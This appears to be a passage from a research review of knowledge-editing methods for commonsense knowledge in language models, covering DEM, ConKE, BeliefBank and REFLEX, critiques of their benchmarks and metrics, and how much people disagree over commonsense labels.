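$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\mathbb{P}_{\delta}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\|\,\mathbb{P}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\right) - \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \mathbb{P}_{\delta}[\,o \mid x_j + p\,].$$

The first term measures how much the additions change the model's predictions for a neutral prompt $p'$. The second term rewards a high probability for the answer $o$ after the prompt $p$, averaged over $N$ different prefixes $x_j$. The balance between the two terms depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. During the search, DEM also varies the names of the people in the prompt.

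For a target of several words, this loss scores each word as if the model had already written the correct earlier ones. When the model writes freely, it may begin with "go" instead of "live", and then a high probability of "happily" after "live" doesn't help. The probability of producing the whole target also falls with each uncertain word. If each of the four words has a probability of 0.8, the model will produce the whole phrase only about 41% of the time when it samples from its predictions, compared with 80% for a one-word label with the same probability.

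The last step updates the weights by applying the MEMIT formula twice, once to the MLP weights, as in PMET, and once to the attention weights. The formula works for attention because an attention layer also ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a weight matrix. For attention, the key is this list, which holds the information the layer has gathered from the prompt so far.

PMET's rule for spreading a change assumes consecutive layers, and Huang and colleagues do not explain how they adapt it when DEM selects layers that are far apart. They also do not report how many items they edited at once. This matters because MEMIT writes a batch of edits into one fixed set of layers, which is not possible in the same way if each item has its own layers.

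### How well the edits worked

The table shows the main results. MEND is an older method that trains a second network to predict weight changes.

| Model and editor | Score | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 12.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.7 | 39.3 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| MEND | 25.8 | 29.5 | 22.7 | 31.3 | 14.7 |
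| MEMIT | 31.6 | 45.6 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 21.8 |
| PMET | 39.8 | 56.8 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 27.9 |
| DEM | 44.3 | 60.3 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B), unedited | 13.7 | 18.7 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 9.2 |
| MEMIT | 33.5 | 42.9 | 27.3 | 36.3 | 23.8 |
| PMET | 40.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 27.7 |
| DEM | 43.5 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 52.9 | 43.4 |

DEM has the highest value in every column for both models. It leads PMET in efficacy by only 3.5 points on each model, and PMET already achieved much of the improvement over MEMIT. DEM's lead is much larger in the Commonsense score, at 13.8 points on GPT-J and 15.7 on LLaMA-2.

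An efficacy of 60.3 is low for a test on the edited prompts themselves. In Li and colleagues' tests, PMET scored 99.5 on the same model after 10,000 factual edits. This gap does not show that common sense is harder to edit than facts, because the factual test only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. When Yang and colleagues let edited models write freely, factual edits succeeded much less often than earlier tests had suggested. The 60.3 could also mean either that about 60% of the edits worked or that the average answer was about 60% similar to its target.

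Repeating an edit did not help much in a small demonstration by Huang and colleagues, who applied MEMIT to the same item once and then five times. The model did not produce the target properly either time, and after five edits it repeated fragments of the target. MEMIT also lowered GPT-J's fluency, a measure that drops when text is repetitive, from 605.3 to 556.9 on the benchmark. Fine-tuning lowered it to 313.5, while DEM did not lower it, scoring 611.3.

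The specificity scores are a more serious problem. Specificity normally measures whether answers about other subjects stay the same, so an unedited model should do well. Unedited GPT-J scored 83.5 on Li and colleagues' factual test, and PMET's edits reduced this to 71.4. On CKEBench, unedited GPT-J has the lowest specificity, at 9.4, and every editing method raises it. An edit cannot preserve a model's answers better than no edit, so CKEBench's specificity score must be measuring something else.

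In the printed item, the unrelated event "PersonX asks the neighbors" has the same target as the edited event, that others want to stop what they are doing. If GPT-4 compares the model's continuation with that target, a higher specificity could mean that the model now gives the edited answer for other events too. Alternatively, the edits may have taught the model to write short phrases in the style of ATOMIC, which would make its text more similar to almost any target in the benchmark and could also raise efficacy. In either case, the specificity results do not show that DEM leaves the model's other commonsense knowledge unchanged.

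The overall score is hard to interpret too, because Huang and colleagues never define it. In Li and colleagues' work, it is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. For DEM on GPT-J, that would be

$$\frac{3}{1/60.3 + 1/57.4 + 1/50.3} \approx 55.7,$$

not 44.3. The same formula gives 52.8 for PMET instead of 39.8, which would reduce DEM's lead from 4.5 points to 2.9. The separate columns are therefore more useful than the overall score.

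### What attention contributes

Huang and colleagues also switched off parts of DEM one at a time, using GPT-J:

| Version | Efficacy | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Full DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| Without per-prompt layer choice | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Without attention edits | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| Without MLP edits | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| Unedited GPT-J | 14.5 | 7.2 |

Editing only attention barely improved on the unedited model. Editing only the MLP layers raised efficacy by 44.0 points, or 96% of the improvement that full DEM achieved. Leaving out attention cost 1.8 points of efficacy and 1.6 of Commonsense. (The paper gives the second drop as 0.6, an arithmetic error.)

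The researchers conclude from the 1.8-point difference that "the Attn layer is crucial for editing commonsense knowledge". Their numbers support a much weaker claim, that editing attention might help a little. Even this is uncertain, because they report no margin of error and such a small difference in GPT-4's similarity judgments could easily be noise.

PMET can serve as a rough fourth combination, since it uses fixed layers and edits only MLP weights. The next table gives efficacy first and the Commonsense score second:

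| | MLP only | MLP and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layers | 56.8 / 27.9 (PMET) | 57.6 / 31.5 |
| Layers chosen for each prompt | 58.5 / 40.1 | 60.3 / 41.7 |

Choosing layers for each prompt raises the Commonsense score by 10 to 12 points, while adding attention raises it by 2 to 4. Most of DEM's advantage over PMET therefore seems to come from the choice of layers. The comparison isn't exact, because PMET edits six layers instead of three, and Huang and colleagues do not specify the fixed layers in their own ablation. DEM also uses different names during its search, which is close to what the Commonsense score tests. PMET does not appear to do this.

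It is still doubtful that the layers need to differ from prompt to prompt. DEM might do just as well with three fixed layers that suit these items better than PMET's do. Gupta and colleagues kept the layers and token fixed across statements, and found that results differed greatly depending on which ones they edited. A fair test would compare DEM with the best fixed set of three layers, and with three layers picked at random for each prompt. It would also help to know why the choice of layers matters so much more for changed names than for the edited prompts, where it added at most 2.7 points of efficacy.

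Li and colleagues had already tested attention edits on facts, with a similar result. When they updated PMET's attention weights as well, efficacy after 10,000 edits stayed at 99.5 and generalization rose from 92.8 to 93.5, but specificity fell from 71.4 to 68.6. They concluded that attention mostly holds general patterns for extracting knowledge and a small amount of factual knowledge, so they left its weights unchanged.

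The two groups reached opposite decisions from similar measurements. Li and colleagues also compared the hidden states going into and out of the layers of GPT-J, using 1,209 facts. They found that the attention output kept changing throughout the model, while the MLP output stabilized after layer 15. They took this to suggest that attention extracts many kinds of information and does not need editing. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, treat a large difference between input and output as a reason to edit a layer.

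The ablation does not rule out that attention stores common sense. The attention matrices that DEM edits in GPT-J are only a quarter the size of the MLP ones, and a formula designed for MLP layers may not work well on them. But if attention layers hold much of a model's knowledge of weddings or insults, DEM made little use of it.

### Later tests of everyday text

No one appears to have repeated these experiments on a current model or tested DEM on another set of commonsense items. Reddy and Kuo did not include DEM in their multiple-choice tests of household knowledge.

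In *CONKE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closer to Huang and colleagues' task. They edited GPT-J and three other models with existing methods, including MEMIT, and had the models complete everyday events from a collection based on ATOMIC. Another model then scored whether each completion was plausible, without requiring it to match one target. Under this scoring, "go on a honeymoon" would count as a good answer to the wedding prompt. The edited models' completions scored as more plausible than those of the unedited models. This result cannot be compared directly with DEM's 60.3, because a model can pass this test without producing the answer an editor wanted.

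## Can a correction reach the other statements it bears on?

A correction to "Soil absorbs oil" is of little use if the model still needs a separate edit for "Soil absorbs grease." After Gupta and colleagues' best edits, GPT-2 XL got fewer than half of such related statements in the PROBE SET right. ConKE tries to do better by editing many related statements along with the original, while BeliefBank leaves the model's weights alone and uses a separate program to find and change answers that contradict each other. BeliefBank has the clearer results, but it depends on rules that people checked by hand. ConKE's tests do not measure how any single correction affects related statements.

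### How far a single edit spreads

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa models with about 100 million parameters to label statements true or false. They used pairs of statements in which one implies the other, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain".

When an unedited model judged the first statement correctly, it also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. The model could have inferred the second from the first, but it could also have learned both separately. A stricter test runs the implication backwards. For example, a model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that a viper is a vertebrate. The models were consistent in this way only 16.5% of the time.

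The researchers then corrected the models' wrong labels, using either ordinary gradient descent or one of two networks trained to produce weight changes. Almost every edit corrected the label of the statement it targeted, and the models then labeled 72% to 76% of the implied statements correctly. Many of those labels were already right before the edit, though. The method that scored 75.5% started from 58.3%, so it closed about two fifths of the gap to 100%. After ten edits in a row, the methods scored only 49% to 61%.

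Edits also spread to statements they shouldn't affect. Hase and colleagues flipped a model's verdict on each of 8,642 statements in turn and recorded which other verdicts changed. Each flip changed more than 1,100 other verdicts on average, and the researchers could see no reason why some statements were linked and others weren't. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) proposes predicting this spillover by comparing the hidden states of pairs of facts, on the view that edits spread between facts whose states are close together.

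*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) ran a similar test on a larger model, Llama-2 7B, with everyday categories. Each edit moved a thing into a new category, and the model then answered multiple-choice questions about the thing's properties. For example, if a cobra is a kind of dog, it should bark and play fetch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score roughly 25%.

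| | New category | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3 | 14 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 23 | 73 |
| ROME | 78 | 43 | 76 |
| New category stated in the prompt | 100 | 47 | 91 |
| People | not tested | 86 | 91 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new category but almost nothing that follows from it. ROME did better, but got only half as many of the changed properties right as people did. Putting the new category in the prompt was barely better than ROME on these properties, which suggests that part of the problem was Llama-2's reasoning rather than the editing method. A stronger model might well infer more of the consequences from the same prompt.

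### How ConKE widens the edit

ConKE first finds a model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give the model an everyday event from AbstractATOMIC, a collection based on ATOMIC, and ask it to supply a relation and a completion. A second model, VERA, scores the result's plausibility from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as implausible.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vera*, trained this scorer on about 7 million everyday statements, from 19 question-answering datasets and two knowledge bases. A multiple-choice question supplies one true statement and several false ones. For the knowledge bases, they made false statements by swapping in random subjects. VERA turns its final hidden state for a statement into a single number $z$, and the score is

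$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

where the constant $T$ makes the scores match, as closely as possible, how often statements are actually true. A score of 0.5 corresponds to $z = 0$.

VERA's accuracy was 85.5% on benchmarks whose training questions it was trained on, and 82% to 83% on others. In a small test on 27 reported commonsense errors by ChatGPT, it caught 20 and wrongly flagged two of the corrected versions. It gave the false statement "It is possible to draw a diagonal line in a triangle" a score of 0.80. Liu and colleagues warn that VERA is not very robust to rewording and negation.

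Once VERA has flagged a mistake, GPT-4o rewrites the item in more general terms, a step called conceptualization. It then produces new specific cases of the general version, which is called instantiation. An invented example shows the idea:

| Step | Event | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Model's mistake | PersonX drinks coffee at midnight | PersonX falls asleep at once |
| Correction | PersonX drinks coffee at midnight | PersonX lies awake |
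| Concept | PersonX has a stimulant late at night | PersonX lies awake |
| New instance | PersonX has an energy drink before bed | PersonX lies awake |

ConKE adds the last two rows to an ordinary edit, and these can be wrong. If GPT-4o had picked "hot drink" as the concept, a new instance might have been chamomile tea, and the editor would have written a mistake into the model. Porada and colleagues had found the same difficulty with hierarchies of kinds. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-4o's items were right.

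The process produced about 160,000 items. The researchers used them to edit Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, ChatGLM2 6B and GPT-J with MEMIT, ROME or GRACE. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores edits in an external dictionary, with an adapter that controls when the dictionary is used. The researchers don't say how many items they wrote into each model. The number matters a great deal, especially for ROME, which works poorly with many edits.

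### What ConKE's scores measure

On new events from the AbstractATOMIC test set, the edited models produced more completions that passed VERA's plausibility check than the unedited models did, and MEMIT and GRACE did best. The average VERA score after MEMIT edits was lower without conceptualization and instantiation.

VERA both selected the mistakes and scored the repairs, so the edits may have taught the models to write text that VERA scores highly. In training, VERA learned to score entries from a later version of ATOMIC as true, so it might give text in ATOMIC's style a high score partly for that style. The edits added a lot of such text to the models.

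Two experts checked a sample of 200 completions, and their ratings followed the same trend as VERA's. But they judged only completions that VERA had already accepted, so their ratings can show how often VERA accepts nonsense but not how often it rejects something sensible.

For example, suppose VERA passes 60% of completions before the edits and 80% after, and the experts accept 90% of the completions it passes both times. If the experts would have rejected everything that VERA rejected, the edits raised the share of plausible completions from 54% to 72%. If they would have accepted 90% of the rejected completions too, the share was 90% both before and after the edits. The experts' ratings would be the same in both scenarios.

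The experts accepted more of the edited models' completions than of the unedited models', which is some evidence of a real improvement, but the sample is small. If the 200 completions were split evenly between the unedited models and the three editing methods, each group had 50, and an acceptance rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. A better check would include rejected completions and hide from the experts which model wrote each one.

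The question-answering results are better evidence, because these benchmarks have their own answer keys. Zhang and colleagues tested their best edited model on five of them, and it scored higher than its unedited version on all five. The largest gains were on aNLI, which asks for the most likely explanation of what happened between two observations, and SocialIQA, which covers social situations. VERA had trained on questions from four of the five benchmarks (all except aNLI), but that could affect the edited models only by influencing which completions were corrected. Testing the weaker edited models as well would show how reliable the gains are.

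None of this shows that a correction reached the statements it bears on. A model could write more plausible completions and do better on benchmarks because it picked up the general style of the edits. The ablation doesn't rule this out, since the version with conceptualization also had many more items to learn from. A fair control would add the same number of ordinary items. A direct test would correct the coffee item alone, with its concept and new instances, and then ask about other stimulants and about chamomile tea. The chamomile question is as important as the other because it checks whether unrelated knowledge stayed the same, and Zhang and colleagues report no test of that. They acknowledge that edits can spread through related concepts in ways that are hard to detect.

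In newer work on facts about entities, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that five existing editors updated on average 62.5% of the related facts that should change in GPT-J, and spoiled 64.7% of those that should stay the same (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*). The paper's method, JNO, lists both kinds of fact before the edit and searches for new values that suit all of them. If the search fails, JNO does not make the edit. JNO improved both measures by at least 7%.

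In JNO's tests, damage was also greater where the facts to be preserved lay close together in the model. This could be a problem for editing commonsense knowledge, because everyday statements share so many words, but the tests did not include any such statements.

### BeliefBank: correcting answers from outside

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, took the other approach and left the model unchanged. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, yes/no questions about animals and plants, and stored each answer in a memory along with the model's confidence in it. A program called a constraint solver then compared the stored answers with a set of rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail".

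Each rule has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. Overruling the model also has a penalty, which depends on how confident the model was. The solver looks for the set of true/false labels with the lowest total:

$$\min\ \lambda \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{overruled answers}} w_i \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{broken rules}} v_j.$$

Here $w_i$ is the model's confidence in answer $i$, $v_j$ is the weight of rule $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the model's own answers count. In one case, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose that its confidence was 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, that $\lambda$ is 1, and that there are two rules with a weight of 1: trees are plants, and no plant is a vertebrate. The main options are then:

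| Change | Overruled answers | Broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A pine is not a vertebrate | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A pine is not a plant | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

The solver therefore drops the answer about vertebrates, as it did in the experiment. The answer about trees supports the answer about plants, so the more correct answers the model gives about pines, the less likely the solver is to keep one odd answer.

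BeliefBank also uses feedback, which means putting up to three stored answers into the prompt for a new question. Macaw first answered that swallows have gills, but it answered that they don't when the prompt included the stored answer that a swallow is not a fish.

The researchers tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. Consistency here is the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy.

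| | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Macaw recognized about 98% of the true statements, but it had plenty of room to improve because only 54% of the statements it labeled true were true. For example, it labeled "a poodle is a bathroom" as true. Rules about which categories exclude each other are well suited to removing such mistakes.

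The gain in F1 is also partly a result of how the test labels were made. Kassner and colleagues labeled a small number of statements about each animal or plant by hand and inferred the rest using the same rules that the solver uses. This resembles the problem with VERA, although most of the rules are uncontroversial and the researchers had filtered many of them by hand.

In one small experiment, a person corrected every wrong answer in the system's memory, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions, and the system then continued with the solver. The final F1 and consistency each rose 2 points more than the corrected answers alone would explain. In this setting, a few corrections therefore reached other statements, by a route that anyone can inspect.

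The solver can also spread mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed that answer. According to Macaw, rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules suggesting that such an animal is a cat outweighed one strong rule against it. Each new collection of rules would require tuning the weights again.

### Where the rules come from

Gathering rules by hand is feasible for 85 animals and plants but hardly for everyday knowledge in general. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the model supply the rules. Its system, REFLEX, prompts a model to explain each possible answer, checks whether the model rates each step of the explanation as true, and then repeats the process for those steps. A solver resolves the contradictions, as in BeliefBank. In one example, the model rated it true that giraffes give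 live birth and that spiders do too, and the solver changed the model's answer about spiders to false.

On three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency from between 86% and 88% to about 96%, but accuracy changed by only +0.5, +1.0 and −0.2 points. The contrast with BeliefBank suggests that BeliefBank's accuracy came largely from the outside knowledge in its rules. A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate if it makes its answers agree with its own mistaken beliefs. Among 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, missing rules and wrong beliefs each contributed to about 30% of the errors. For example, it answered that a person cannot survive losing a lung because it never generated the rule that one lung is enough.

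Another approach is to train the rules into the model, so that it needs no solver when it answers. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) does this with BeliefBank's rules, and tests whether a model trained on only the conditions and the rules can work out the conclusions.

Newer models may also need less help staying coherent. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested later models on the same kind of pairs as the viper example and found that they can be fairly coherent, with larger models somewhat more so. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that this description generally fits better as capability increases. Both results are about unedited models. A coherent model may not stay coherent when an editor changes one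 of its answers directly, because the edit bypasses whatever reasoning kept the answers consistent.

Even with a perfect method, we would need to know what should follow from a correction, and for common sense this is often a matter of degree. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a newly discovered animal that turns out to be a vertebrate. This should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but it is hard to say by how much, and experts could reasonably disagree.

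They trained a small model of 83 million parameters on text about an artificial world in which, for example, a person's place of study made certain occupations more likely. This let them calculate exactly what a rational reader of the same text would believe after each edit. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the edited model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. A larger model might do better, but outside an artificial world, researchers usually can't calculate the right answers to check it against.

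## How can success be measured when common sense has no single right answer?

An editor's score depends on the labels behind it, and for everyday statements these labels can conflict. One item in the PROBE SET, Gupta and colleagues' collection of related statements, starts from the 20Q statement "Furnishings make noise", which has the label False. These are some of the statements that go with it:

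| Statement | Type | Answer that scores |
|---|---|---|
| Furnishings make sound | Affected neighbour | False |
| Furniture can be noisy | Affected paraphrase | False |
| Inanimate objects cannot make noise | Affected reasoning | True |
| Computers make noise | Unaffected neighbour | Same as before the edit |

"Furniture can be noisy" is not really a paraphrase. The original is about what furnishings ordinarily do, while the new version is about what is possible, and it is true because some chairs creak. The reasoning statement has the opposite problem. The researchers asked GPT-3 for a two-step explanation of "Furnishings do not make noise", and the second step is false because some inanimate objects, such as computers, hum.

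To get full marks, a model that labeled "Computers make noise" true before the edit must still label it true afterward, while also labeling true the claim that inanimate objects cannot make noise. An editing method that does well on this item has probably trained the model to answer False when a word for furniture appears with a word for noise. A model whose answers reflected that furniture is mostly quiet but sometimes creaks would lose points.

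Another flaw in the score for unaffected neighbours is that it rewards an unchanged answer even if that answer was wrong. Before the edit, the models wrongly accepted "Tree kick ball", and they may well have accepted "Tree kick rock" too. If so, an edit that corrected both would lose a point for the second, which counts as an unaffected neighbour.

These examples come from the four items that Gupta and colleagues picked at random to print. Four items are too few to estimate how many labels are bad, but the problems are serious enough that a lead of a few points on the PROBE SET means little.

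### What each way of scoring hides

Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because each scoring format also leaves something out.

| Format | Example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| True or False | MEMIT_CSK | Degrees of plausibility |
| Multiple choice | CaseEdit | Whether the chosen option is any good |
| Similarity to a target, judged by a model | DEM | Other good answers |
| Learned plausibility score | ConKE | The scorer's own mistakes |

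When a model must label each statement True or False, an edit that raises the probability of the right label from 49% to 51% counts as a complete success. The model also can't answer "sometimes", which is arguably the best answer to whether furniture is noisy.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by rejecting the wrong options. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to audit HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks how a described scene continues, and found utterly implausible wrong options in 85.1% of the questions.

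The test format can even change which editor looks best. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, edited facts in GPT-J, 16 at a time, and scored the edits in several ways. MEMIT ranked first of four editors, with 86.6%, when the new answer only had to be more likely than the old one, but last, with 31.2%, when each token of the new answer had to be the model's most likely prediction. It had often raised the new answer above the old one without making it the most likely answer overall.

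Scoring answers by their similarity to a target penalises sensible alternatives, and the scores also depend on the judge. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.7 to 0.9 for stories in Indonesian, Chinese and Modern Standard Arabic. For stories in English, some correlations were zero or negative, including −0.6 for the fluency of the Egyptian ones. GPT-4o matched people well where the human raters agreed with each other, so a model judge may be least reliable where people disagree and a second opinion would be useful.

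A learned scorer such as VERA rates plausibility by degree, but it makes mistakes, and ConKE uses a cutoff to convert VERA's scores into True/False labels.

### Ranking answers by how much they change a sentence

ComPaSS, Cui and colleagues' method, tries to grade plausibility by how much an added detail changes a sentence's meaning, rather than by asking a model for a verdict or using the probability of a string. It relies on the fact that people leave the obvious unsaid. Adding "black" to "There is a penguin" changes the meaning very little, because a listener would have assumed it, whereas adding "green" changes it a lot.

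The method turns both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, $r_0$ for the plain sentence and $r_i$ for the version with detail $i$. It then ranks the details by how similar the two lists are, for example by their cosine similarity:

$$p_i = \frac{r_0 \cdot r_i}{\|r_0\|\,\|r_i\|}.$$

For open questions, GPT-4 first turns each question and answer into a statement. The plain version of the statement has a blank in place of the answer.

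Cui and colleagues compared these rankings with human ones, using a rank correlation that is 100 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. One test covered the colours of 521 objects, and another covered possible answers to 55 everyday questions.

| Method | Colours | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, string probability | 51.3 | 48.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ComPaSS | 58.5 | 49.0 |
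| VERA | 58.9 | 45.8 |
| EVA-CLIP, ComPaSS | 62.9 | 41.5 |

EVA-CLIP learned from images as well as text, which probably explains why it did best on colours and worst on the questions. Images also help models estimate how common black sheep are, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated. There were only 55 questions, so Mistral's one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

ComPaSS would be hard to use for scoring edits. It ranks options against each other and has no threshold for plausibility, so it could show that an edit moved "oil" above "fire" as something soil absorbs, but not that the model now rates "oil" as plausible. Testing the edited model would also require taking the sentence representations from that model. Cui and colleagues' Mistral had extra training to tell similar and dissimilar sentences apart. Without such training, RoBERTa ranked colours in a second dataset worse with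 ComPaSS (22.7) than with string probabilities (33.6).

The colour test also measures typicality more than plausibility. A black sheep is entirely plausible, so a good ranking should put it low only because it is rare.

### Pairs of answers that can both be right

Another approach keeps multiple choice but allows more than one good answer. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, started from about 5,000 existing questions and had GPT-4o-mini write three plausible and four implausible answers to each. A program then joined the answers in pairs. For example, if Sammy wants to go where the people are, these are all correct options:

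- local events AND social venues (both plausible)
- local events OR empty parks (at least one plausible)
- NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks (both implausible)

The table shows F1 scores on items from the human-checked half of the test set. The models in all but the last row had no examples or training for the task.

| Model | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 62.2 | 13.1 |
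| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.5 | 70.1 | 39.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 93.6 | 94.4 | 89.5 |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the untuned LLaMA model did worse than chance on NEITHER/NOR. It may have chosen answers that sounded plausible and ignored the "neither". Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the logic rather than in common sense. In a separate test, models judged single answers correctly 79% of the time. People got seven of the ten NEITHER/NOR items right, but ten examples of each type are too few for a precise human baseline.

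Two annotators checked the single answers for 250 questions. They recorded whether they accepted each answer themselves and whether they thought most others would. They judged 96.4% of the OR labels correct, but only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR labels. If the test kept its original labels, the fine-tuned model's score of 89.5 must include some answers that match wrong labels.

After an edit that makes "rice" more likely as something people eat, a tester could use this format to check whether the model still accepts "rice AND bread", which ordinary edit tests miss. The format still has a True/False cutoff, though, because each single answer is labeled 1 or 0. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) includes an item about where people throw confetti from rooftops. It labels "public events" 1 and "business functions" 0, though a company's street party would seem to be both.

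### What an edit request leaves open

All these formats rely on someone knowing what the edited model should answer. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues argue that an edit request rarely determines this. If we learn that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. A rational reader's conclusion also depends on their prior beliefs. Edit requests usually come without the source or context people would use to interpret them and decide how far to trust them.

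The same is true of the request to make "Furnishings make noise" false. It has at least two readings. On the strict reading, no furnishing ever makes a sound. On the ordinary reading, furnishings are not noisy things, though some of them creak. Let $s$ be the probability that the strict reading is the intended one, and suppose that "Furniture can be noisy" has a probability of 0 on the strict reading and 0.95 on the ordinary one. After the edit, its probability should be

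$$P(\text{furniture can be noisy}) = s \times 0 + (1 - s) \times 0.95.$$

A reader who puts $s$ at 0.2 gets 0.76, and one who puts it at 0.8 gets 0.19. Both have reasoned correctly from the same edit, but a True/False test would mark one of them wrong. (The numbers are invented, but Hase and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum to compute the right answers in their artificial world.)

Asking annotators for probabilities instead of labels would help, but it is unclear how to combine their answers. If half of the annotators say 0.9 and half say 0.1, the average is 0.5, which none of them believes.

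It is also unclear which of a model's outputs should express its degree of belief. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by writing that it is 80% sure. Editing the probability of "True" may not change what the model writes, so it could label "Furnishings make noise" False with near certainty and still write that old chairs creak, which would be the best outcome in this case.

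These may be problems for belief revision in general, but people still manage to correct each other, partly because they can ask what a correction means. An editing method gets only a sentence and a label, so whoever writes the test has to choose an interpretation and should state it.

### Whose common sense?

People also disagree about the original statements. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to rate answers from nine benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. Their responses matched the official label 69.7% of the time on average, and 68% of the time for Social IQA, a test of everyday social situations. In one item, the official label for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. The researchers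 chose benchmarks on subjective matters such as morality and humour, so average agreement would probably be higher for physical common sense.

A larger study covers a wider range of statements. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people in the United States. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. If $d$ is the share who agree and $a$ the share who correctly predict the majority view, the statement's score is

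$$m = \sqrt{2\,|d - 0.5| \times a}.$$

The statement "Experience is imperative to run a country" scores about 0.83, because 86% of raters agreed with it and 95% predicted that most others would. A statement that divides raters evenly scores zero. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves and scored every statement separately for each half, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60.

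This somewhat overstates the disagreement. Each statement had about 23 raters, so each half had only 11 or 12, and scores from so few people vary by chance. The collection also includes aphorisms and lines from campaign emails, which are more debatable than anything in PEP3k.

Some disagreements are cultural. *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (Acquaye, An and Rudinger, 2024) asked people in Ghana and the United States the same everyday questions. Ghanaians preferred to dry herbs in the sun and save coins in a susu box, while Americans preferred a food dehydrator and a piggy bank. When a question named no country, Llama 3 70B chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23%. The researchers looked for questions on which the groups would differ, so their results don't measure how common such differences are. Identifying these differences also takes judgment, since *Global PIQA* (2025),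 a test covering more than 100 languages, describes cultural specificity as "fairly subjective".

An edit to a model's weights applies to everyone who uses it. Installing the majority view would make "piggy bank" right for one country and wrong for another, and the household edits in CaseEdit would be wrong almost everywhere else. For statements like these, a better target is an answer that depends on the context. Acquaye and colleagues' questions come in Ghanaian, American and unspecified versions, so they could show whether an edit meant for one country changes the answers for the other.

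Most of this probably doesn't matter for statements like "Trees kick balls". People can judge those without reference to a particular culture, and the PEP3k voters rarely disagreed. Nguyen and colleagues' results support this, since statements of fact scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale, and statements about the physical world also scored higher than those about social life. For such judgments, a True/False label is a reasonable measure of whether the edit itself worked, although the "Tree kick rock" example shows that scoring the edit's neighbours can still go wrong.

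The undisputed statements may also be least in need of editing. Hase and colleagues point out that as models learn more, their remaining errors fall on questions that are harder to label. If this also holds for common sense, editors of current models will mostly deal with disputable statements like "Furniture can be noisy" and rarely with clear ones like "Trees kick balls".

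## Can an edit make a model accept the atypical or the implausible?

Editing can make a model go against common sense, but whether it works depends on the method and on how far the new claim is from the model's existing knowledge. Direct edits to the weights can make a small model choose an unusual use for a household object in a multiple-choice test. In broader tests with false claims, such edits mostly failed to change a model's reasoning or behavior, while training on thousands of synthetic documents often succeeded. Even this training was unreliable when a claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

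### Butter knives that tighten screws

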